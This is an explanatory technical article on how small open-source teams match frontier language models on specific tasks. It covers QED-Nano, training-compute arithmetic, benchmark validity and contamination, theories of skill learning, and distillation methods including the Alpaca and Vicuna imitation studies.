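# How small open-source teams match frontier AI models on specific tasks

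## The capability gap and what a small team starts with

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and writes more of it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. Almost all of them come from a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which spend billions of dollars on computing and let outsiders use the models only through interfaces the companies control. Yet groups with a tiny fraction of that money sometimes report that their own model matches a frontier model on a specific task. If those reports are correct, a capability that exists in only one laboratory today may soon be available to many people.

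One such report came in April 2026 from eight researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets for download) and Project Numina, which collects mathematics problems for training AI. Their model, QED-Nano, writes proofs for Olympiad-style problems. It has 4 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 56.9 per cent on the IMO-ProofBench benchmark, compared with 58.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. To reach that score, QED-Nano needed extra software that let it use about two million tokens on each problem.

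That looks like a tie, but whether it is one depends on how much of QED-Nano the eight researchers made themselves and how much we can conclude from a benchmark score.

### How a model is made, and where a small team comes in

Work on a language model starts with pre-training. The developer gathers a very large body of text and has the network predict each token from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters, θ, so as to lower

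$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave it. A confident right guess adds almost nothing to the sum; a confident wrong one adds a lot. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. What comes out is a base model, which has picked up grammar, facts and some reasoning but may well continue a question instead of answering it. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, describe this as the most resource-intensive stage, and it is the one that a small team cannot pay for at anything like frontier scale.

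Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer collects requests paired with good answers and goes on lowering the same sum, now over the answer tokens only, so that the model learns to reproduce those answers. Reinforcement learning does without the example answers. The model writes attempts of its own, a grader scores them, and training pushes up the expected score

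$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\; o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

Here $q$ is a question from the training set $D$, $o$ is an attempt by the model (written $\pi_\theta$), and $r(o)$ is the attempt's score. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes two sources for this score: a reward model, which is a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, and rules that compare the output with a reference answer. Training with rule-based scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Once a team has problems with known answers, scoring each further attempt this way costs almost nothing.

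Real pipelines have more steps than this. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies released checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from six stages. Mid-training (more prediction, on a smaller, better-chosen body of text) and an extension to longer inputs come between pre-training and SFT. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, comes between SFT and reinforcement learning.

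After training, the model's weights stay fixed, but a developer can still improve its results with a scaffold, which is software that runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools, and checks, summarises or combines its attempts. QED-Nano achieved its score with a scaffold of this kind, using two million tokens per problem.

A small team usually skips pre-training. It downloads someone else's model, gives it a further, much narrower round of post-training, and may build a scaffold. Qu and colleagues began with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already post-trained, and took example proofs from a 685-billion-parameter mathematics model by DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The model they compared with Gemini 3 Pro therefore built on both companies' work, and the team had paid for only the last part of its development.

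### Open weights, fully open models and small teams

How much a team can do with somebody else's model depends on what the developer has released. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders can send it requests and read the replies, but they can train it further only if the developer sells that as a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them and train them further, under licences that range from permissive to fairly restrictive. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code.

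In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) counts Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight. His fully open examples include Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute Ai2. He treats openness as a spectrum and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between these two groups because Nvidia releases much but not all of their data.

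The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the best-known definition of "open source", asks for weights, code, and either the training data or a sufficiently detailed account of it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases meets the data requirement. Some models do go further. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss team, provides the weights from each stage of post-training, along with the datasets and the training and evaluation code, so that others can retrace every step. Weights are enough for a team that only wants to train a specialist, but the data matters for checking whether the starting model was trained on the test.

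"Open-source team" is a loose term that covers university groups, non-profits, volunteers and small firms, often in combination, as with QED-Nano. These teams have little money and computing power, but they don't always have few people. BigScience, which built the BLOOM model, had over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries, and the French government subsidised its supercomputer time.

The companies behind the best-known open-weight models should not be counted as small teams. According to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, a Bloomberg report of October 2026, Moonshot's last private fundraising valued it at about $50 billion, and its recurring revenue is about $1 billion a year. A few months earlier, Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, reported that DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $59 billion and that Zhipu, also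 known as Z.ai, was valued at $80 billion. When Moonshot's Kimi or Zhipu's GLM comes near the frontier, it shows what a large company can do with less computing power than its American rivals. Small teams benefit because they can build on these releases, though they concentrate on a few of them. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 per cent of downloads.

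### What "matching" can mean

PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, from November 2026, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, and that a Tencent model came first in a blind test judged by 213 financial professionals. The headline reads as a claim about overall ability, but matching a model on one benchmark, on a task in real use, and in general are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

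Equality on one benchmark is the easiest kind to show. Both models must be tested on the same problems with the same grader and a comparable number of attempts and amount of computation, and neither may have trained on the test. The benchmark also needs enough problems. If a model solves about half of $N$ independent problems, its score has a standard error of roughly $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, which is 8 percentage points for 40 problems and a little over 2 for 500. A two-point gap on a small benchmark is therefore no evidence that the models differ and only weak evidence that they are equal.

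To show that its model equals a frontier model on a task in real use, a team needs the people who would use the output to judge it, ideally without knowing which model produced it. A study by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggests how much such judgements can differ from benchmark scores. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects and counts a repair as correct if the project's tests pass. METR had four maintainers of three such projects review 296 AI-written repairs as they would any contribution, and they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. The maintainers were not fully consistent, as they accepted only 68 per cent of human repairs that had already been added to the projects. After adjusting for this, METR still found an acceptance rate about 24 percentage points below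 the benchmark score.

The models in METR's study had one try and no feedback, so the study does not show that they could not do better. The newest of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. In METR's sample, 60 repairs by Claude Opus 4 and 61 by GPT-5 passed the tests, nearly a tie on the benchmark, but METR judged GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. OpenAI warns that tests can also reject valid solutions if they were written to validate one specific change.

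To match a frontier model in general, a model must come close to it on a wide range of unrelated tests. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the October 2026 edition, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of any model on one of the nine, a test of work in a computer terminal, but its overall score was 46, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 for Kimi and 65 for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight models lag the frontier overall by about four months on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

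Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. They call it construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks the idea into parts, two of which apply directly. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of an ability, and any general claim depends on it. Ecological validity is whether the test is relevant to real settings, and the example of METR's maintainers concerns this part. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

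### Attempts, leaks and private tests

Even the modest claim, equality on one benchmark, can mislead if the two models had different numbers of attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. To estimate it for one problem, an evaluator draws $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ that pass, and computes

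$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. Chen and colleagues introduced the formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because the obvious shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, where $c/n$ is the observed success rate, is too low on average. If one of ten attempts succeeds, the formula gives a pass@10 of 1, while the shortcut gives about 0.65. The two nearly agree when there are many attempts. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 0.25, and pass@10 is 0.948 by the formula and 0.944 by the shortcut. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds the condition that the attempts be independent draws from the model.

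The same model succeeds 25% or 95% of the time, depending on how many attempts are counted. The higher rate is useful only if something can identify the successful attempt. That is easy for code with a good test suite but hard for a proof, and much of a scaffold's work consists of selecting and repairing attempts. It may be fair to say that a small model with a scaffold equals a large one, as long as everyone understands that the comparison is about the whole system and its running cost.

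Contamination, where the training data contains test problems or close copies of them, is harder to detect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: copies of the benchmark's own files, web pages that discuss the problems, fine-tuning sets with similar questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Filters that look for matching strings miss paraphrases. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that even access-controlled benchmarks can leak through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Contamination can reach a small team through its starting model, its teacher model and its own training set, and the team has full control only over the training set.

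Outsiders can search public training data for test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search of one public corpus, DCLM-baseline, that flagged 27.7 per cent of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The training data for Qwen and Gemini is not public, so nobody outside Alibaba or Google can run the same search on it.

An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) indicates how much benchmark contamination can raise scores. It fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways and measured average pass@1 on six benchmarks. The model scored 42.47 with 15,000 clean examples, 53.27 with 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks, and 61.18 with 1.2 million clean examples. Adding the benchmarks to the training data therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using eighty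 times as much clean data.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of 47 publicly released models, found that the inflation was largely uniform across models, so a ranking can still be right even though every score in it is too high. The ranking is probably less reliable for a specialist model, because its makers have trained it on a narrow set of problems that resemble the test.

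A private test set, whose questions or answers the owner never publishes, closes most of these routes. The October 2026 edition of the Artificial Analysis index put 60 per cent of its weight on private tests or held-out answers, and the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Part of that increase may reflect different tasks rather than contamination, because the same revision dropped three benchmarks, added two and changed others. Outsiders also cannot check a private test's questions for mistakes. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send the questions through the developer's interface, whereas an open-weight model can run on the evaluator's own machines.

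### Kinds of evidence

Evidence that small teams can match the frontier comes in several kinds, and none is free of a serious weakness.

- Cost arithmetic and theory can explain why one task should be cheaper to match than general ability. They lean on assumptions, and they do not show that any actual model has done it.
- Controlled experiments change one ingredient at a time, which makes cause and effect fairly clear. Most use small models, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.
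- Project reports describe whole working systems, but the team chose the benchmark, the rival and often the grader, and teams seldom write up their failures.
- Contests and tests with new problems rule out most contamination. They tend to be short, so luck plays a large part.
- Comparisons on working tasks come nearest to real use. Each covers one narrow job, often with data that nobody else can inspect, and the frontier model may have had less careful preparation than the specialist.
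- Records of licences, starting models and teachers establish what a team relied on, not what it could have managed without.
- Measured lags span many models and several years, but they mostly follow the general scores of companies the size of Moonshot, and say little about a specialist from a university group.

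## Why one task costs far less to match than general ability

To compare the cost of training runs, researchers count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. For a standard language model the total is roughly

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model trains on. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should then change takes about twice as much again, which makes six. The rule ignores some work, such as relating distant parts of a long input to each other, but it is good enough for comparing runs whose costs differ by factors of thousands.

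QED-Nano's starting model belongs to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba pre-trained every model in the family, including the small ones, on about 36 trillion tokens. For a model with 4 billion parameters that makes

$$6 \times (4\times10^{9}) \times (3.6\times10^{13}) \approx 8.6\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens takes $2.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, or 1/36,000 as much as pre-training. This is the ratio between the two amounts of text, because the model's size cancels out. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, running at half its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, would take about 43 hours for the fine-tuning and about 175 years for the pre-training.

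Reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026), researchers trained two Qwen models on 500 path-finding puzzles. The 4-billion-parameter model took about 500 A100-hours and the 8-billion one about 1,000. Pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same chips would take about 3,000 times as many hours as the smaller run.

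These figures cover only the run that worked. Teams also pay for failed runs and preliminary experiments. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computation on experiments than on final training runs. Producing the training examples takes computation too. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use, and DeepSeek-R1, a popular teacher, uses 37 billion parameters at a time. Writing the billion tokens in the example above with DeepSeek-R1 would take $7.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, three times as much as the fine-tuning. Training the teacher took far more, about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP by an estimate that Ho cites, but DeepSeek paid for that. The figures also omit the computation Alibaba used to build the starting model, Qwen3, including the use of earlier Qwen models to write trillions of its training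 tokens.

Ho puts a junior research scientist's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. For a training run that uses one chip for two days, wages are surely a larger expense than computation. But a team could run a hundred such fine-tunings, keep only one, and still use less than 0.3 per cent of the computation that went into pre-training.

### Rare skills and small models

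That fine-tuning is cheap doesn't explain why so little of it should be enough, or why a small model should have room for an ability that otherwise appears only in very large ones. One possible explanation comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that what a language model learns comes in separate pieces, or quanta, such as a fact, a small algorithm, or the habit of continuing a numbered list. A network either has a given piece or lacks it. Some pieces help with prediction far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns them in that order. If the $k$-th most useful piece helps on a share

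$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

of the examples, then a network that has learned the first $n$ pieces still has an avoidable loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. This matches the smooth improvement that researchers see as models grow, even though each single skill arrives abruptly.

Network size and training data both limit $n$. If every piece takes up $c$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/c$ pieces. If a network must train on $\tau$ examples that use a piece to learn that piece, $D$ examples are enough only for pieces with $Dp_k \ge \tau$.

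On an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of different frequency, small networks behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They learned common subtasks before rare ones, each at a fairly definite network size or amount of data. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha \approx 0.083$ in the Pythia models, which implies that skill frequencies fall off with an exponent of −1.08. When they sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to need the same skill, they got −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory, but also with many others.

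For example, suppose that $\alpha = 0.083$ and that each skill needs 1 million parameters and 1,000 examples (the last two numbers are invented). A model with 100 million parameters then has room for 100 skills. The task needs ten skills that rank 1,001st to 1,010th in ordinary text, so the model doesn't learn them. Now suppose a tenth of the training examples are replaced with examples of the task, spread evenly over the ten skills.

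| | Ordinary text | A tenth of examples from the task |
|---|---|---|
| How often each of the ten skills helps | 1 example in about 23,000 | 1 example in about 100 |
| Rank of the ten among all skills | 1,001 to 1,010 | 7 to 16 |
| Parameters needed to reach all ten | 1,010 million | 16 million |
| Examples needed | about 23 million | about 100,000 |

The same 100-million-parameter model now learns all ten skills, but no longer has room for those that ranked 91st to 100th in ordinary text. A general model would need ten times as many parameters to do this task equally well, because it would first have to learn a thousand skills that are more common in ordinary text.

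### Where this account breaks down

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, with less encouraging results than those in the table. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, mixed them into web text and trained models from scratch. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up 25 per cent of the data or less. Above 30 per cent, it began to improve steadily. At 20 per cent, training sixteen times longer made no difference, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

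Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model with limited capacity to a knapsack, which is best filled with whatever reduces the total loss most for the space it takes. The biographies made up a fifth of the data but covered 320,000 people, so each fact was still rare, and learning it reduced the loss less than learning patterns in the web text. The models did better when the researchers cut the number of biographies or added shorter restatements of the same facts. The same kind of threshold appeared when the models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line.

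This mostly helps small teams, since nearly all of their fine-tuning data can be about the task. It also suggests choosing tasks that use a modest number of skills repeatedly, which should fit into a small model much more easily than tasks that depend on a huge number of separate facts.

The table also treats skills as independent, which is probably its worst simplification. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to tell whether the sum of 16 bits was odd or even, a task that combines four simpler ones, each covering 4 of the bits. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included the simple tasks. The researchers call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need a broad body of text. Still, the experiment gives one reason why small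 teams start from a broad model, which someone else has already paid to train in the simple skills, instead of training a narrow one from nothing.

In another experiment with a similar result, the same researchers wanted a small network that predicts Python code. Cutting parts out of Llama 3.2 1B, a general model from Meta, and retraining the rest took much less data than training a network of that size from scratch, with or without a teacher model. After retraining, cutting out random parts worked about as well as cutting out the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The researchers could not isolate the Python skills in any one part of the model.

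The theory itself is in doubt. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", because real models usually improve gradually as they grow. The predicted order of learning has somewhat more support. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) reproduces it in a simplified setting and suggests, partly as speculation, that in real networks the parameters useful for frequent skills change much faster. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark also leave open the possibility that a model's ability comes from one general algorithm rather than many separate skills. If so, it may be hard to build a narrow model as strong as a general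 one.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how much a real method helps, which the quantization model cannot do. If a model was trained with $C$ FLOP, $C'$ is the estimated training computation that a model of the same family would need to reach, without the method, the score that the original model reaches with it. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means that the method raised this score as much as training with five times the computation would have.

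"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses published results to estimate how much extra training computation would产生 the same improvement as each of a range of methods. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase and many matched more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of pre-training. But the gain from any one method depended heavily on the test. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, beat a model trained with twenty times as much computation on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though it could use a translation system.

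The clearest case is Minerva, which Google made by training its PaLM models further on 118 gigabytes of carefully cleaned scientific text, at about a tenth of the cost of pre-training. On MATH, a set of hard competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the extra training was worth more than a 67-fold increase in model size. On two easier tests, one of them school word problems, the same training was worth only about a fivefold increase.

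Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to distrust estimates that narrow training is equivalent to 67 times the pre-training or more, including the figure of 1,700 they got by fitting a curve for MATH. A large gain may only mean that more pre-training barely helps on that test. The people who develop a method also usually choose which test results to report. PaLM 540B was trained on too little text for its size, which makes any small model that beats it look better than it is. The measure also leaves out labour. One method needed people to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

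All of those models are now several generations old. A later paper, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), covers reasoning models, which write out long reasoning traces before they answer. It estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on two mathematics tests and one science test. Reasoning training helps a great deal in these subjects, so the gain across all of a model's abilities is probably smaller.

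Another approach is to track the least training computation any model has needed to reach a given score, regardless of method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, does this with the Artificial Analysis index in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It finds that the amount falls about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that such figures overstate progress, because developers tune later models more closely to the benchmarks and perhaps because test problems leak into training data over time. Both objections apply fully to small specialist models.

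### Three ways to catch up with a tenth of the computation

A method with a large gain does not necessarily help a poorer laboratory catch up, because the richer one can use it too. Ho's article for Epoch AI is about companies with roughly a tenth of the frontier's computation. In 2025, he reports, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu together. If $e$ is how efficiently a laboratory uses its computation $C$, the gap between the richer laboratory $r$ and the poorer one $p$ is

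$$\frac{e_r\,C_r}{e_p\,C_p}$$

A method that doubles both $e_r$ and $e_p$ does not change this fraction. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer side more, and Ho judges three possible methods by that condition.

Ho thinks that richer laboratories, if anything, innovate faster than poorer ones. The Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Testing ideas takes computation, and richer companies can pay for the best researchers. Some inventions also help more at larger scale. Ho gives the Transformer as an example, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts such inventions with ones like layer normalisation, a technique for stabilising training that helps at every size. Still, a poorer laboratory could invent better methods faster. DeepSeek, for example,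 came up with the form of reinforcement learning that the researchers used on the path-finding puzzles above. Scarcity may also push people towards risky ideas that save computation, while a laboratory with an enormous training run has more to lose if an idea fails.

Copying a frontier laboratory's ideas takes less work than developing them. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1, and academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, about as quickly. But frontier laboratories can copy ideas too, most easily from teams that publish everything. A laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep making progress during that time. Ho doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold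 gap.

Training on answers from the richer laboratory's own models fits the condition best. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so the method cannot improve the largest models, as Davidson and colleagues had already noted. Leaders also benefit, because they use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their products. The method needs only a modest amount of text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, which is 1/9,000 of the pre-training for a 4-billion-parameter student.

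How much computation distillation saves is uncertain, and Ho calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. When DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher, the saving was far larger on a mathematics test than on a science test. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation lets a laboratory come very close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. He also guesses that the saving is much bigger for anyone who wants only narrow abilities. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. QED-Nano is about 170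 times smaller than the model that wrote its example proofs, but its makers only wanted it to write proofs.

Distillation does little to help the smallest teams match general ability. If it narrows the gap in computation fivefold, a tenfold gap shrinks to twofold, but a university group with a ten-thousandth of the frontier's computation still faces a 2,000-fold gap.

On a single task, though, the condition is too strict, because scores have a ceiling and a method that helps both sides equally can still bring them together. Suppose the odds of solving a problem are proportional to $eC$, and the richer laboratory's model solves 91 per cent of the problems (odds of ten to one) while the poorer one's solves 50 per cent (one to one). A method that makes both ten times as efficient raises the scores to 99 and 91 per cent, so the gap falls from 41 points to 8. A second such method reduces it to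 1 point. Ho's measure of the gap would not change, and on a harder task the two models' scores would be as far apart as before.

The same thing happens with any fixed standard that a model has to meet. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency, a distinction that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had drawn for training data. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, and the performance effect is that a given budget produces better performance. When efficiency improves for everyone, poorer developers eventually reach a capability that only the richest had before, but by then the richest have better models.

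Some methods help weaker models more, even without extra training. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. Over 72 runs, the scaffolds produced large and reliable gains, mostly on problems that the strong model could reduce to explicit rules, and helped less with the hardest reasoning. When the model using a scaffold was stronger, it made fewer mistakes to correct, and the scaffold was more likely to spoil answers that were already right.

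## Controlled experiments on distillation

Ho's guess that distillation can make up for having several times less compute is based on finished models such as Olmo 3 and GPT-5-mini, whose developers changed many things at once. Controlled experiments vary only the teacher, the student or the examples, so they make it easier to tell which abilities a student got from its teacher and which it already had.

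### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Classic distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same text, and at each position each of them gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary $V$. Training lowers the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{v \in V} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

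where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p_\theta(v)$ is the student's. The sum is zero when the lists agree. Ordinary text shows only the token that really came next. The teacher's list also shows which other tokens would have been reasonable, so the student learns more from each position.

A team needs the teacher's weights to get these lists of next-token probabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) notes that the interfaces of closed models such as ChatGPT hide them. The two models must also split text into the same tokens, or the lists don't line up. The lists also take a lot of storage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) calculates that one position takes 129 kilobytes with a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens. In its experiments, keeping only the 128 largest probabilities raised the student's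 loss by 0.11, but mixing in some ordinary next-token prediction removed nearly all of that increase.

A team that can see only the teacher's text output can fine-tune the student on it. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's answer, which may include its reasoning trace, as the example to reproduce. If the answers are plain random samples from the teacher, the average loss equals the KL divergence between teacher and student over whole answers, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Training on text therefore has the same target as training on the teacher's full lists of token probabilities, but with more noise. Training on text also works when the two models use different tokens.

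This method has a weakness, though. During training the student always continues text that the teacher wrote. In use it continues its own text, mistakes included, and it has had no practice in recovering from them. On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student do the writing:

1. The student writes an answer to a request.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
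3. Each token receives a reward, $r_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

If the student gave its token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher would have given it 5 per cent, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 20 per cent and the teacher 60, the reward is +1.1. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker usually gives one score to a whole attempt, whereas this method scores every token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) says that this assigns credit more precisely and that the method also limits the build-up of errors.

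On average these rewards lower the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T)$, which swaps the student and teacher in the forward divergence. The order matters when a small student cannot copy its teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 49 per cent to each of two good tokens and 2 per cent to a bad one. One student puts 96 per cent on a single good token and 2 per cent on each of the others, while a second puts a third on each. The forward divergence is 1.24 for the first student and 0.32 for the second, so minimising it favours the second, even though that student picks the bad token a third of the time. Minimising the reverse divergence, which is 0.58 for the first and 0.68 for the second, favours the student that almost always picks the same good token.

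The forward form can still be better for predicting real text. When Busbridge and colleagues distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student during pre-training, the student's loss on real text was 2.42 with the forward form and 2.70 with the reverse form. Predicting text well requires covering everything that might come next, whereas answering a question takes only one good answer.

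| Method | Who writes the text | What the team needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, in practice the weights |
| Fine-tuning on answers or traces | The teacher | Text only |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for the tokens the student chose, in practice the weights |

All three methods change the student, so the team also needs the student's weights. On-policy distillation usually requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary as well. *SimOPD* (2026) assumes this, but *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to teachers and students from different model families. A small team can therefore learn from a closed frontier model only through text, and needs an open-weight teacher for anything more.

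### Alpaca, Vicuna and the "no moat" memo

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. They put the cost at under $600. Vicuna, released within weeks, was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The Vicuna team said it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge.

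In May the newsletter SemiAnalysis published "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a leaked memo by a Google researcher. The memo argued that open-source developers were already doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good.

Gudibande and colleagues tested the claim the same month. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations on the public web. Then they showed about 70 crowd workers pairs of answers to 255 new requests, without telling them which model had written each answer. The workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

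On the benchmarks, however, the imitation models did no better than the untuned LLaMA, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered a broad exam, factual questions and programming problems. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger starting model did. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitation models had copied ChatGPT's style much more than its knowledge, and that raters without the expertise or time to check had missed this.

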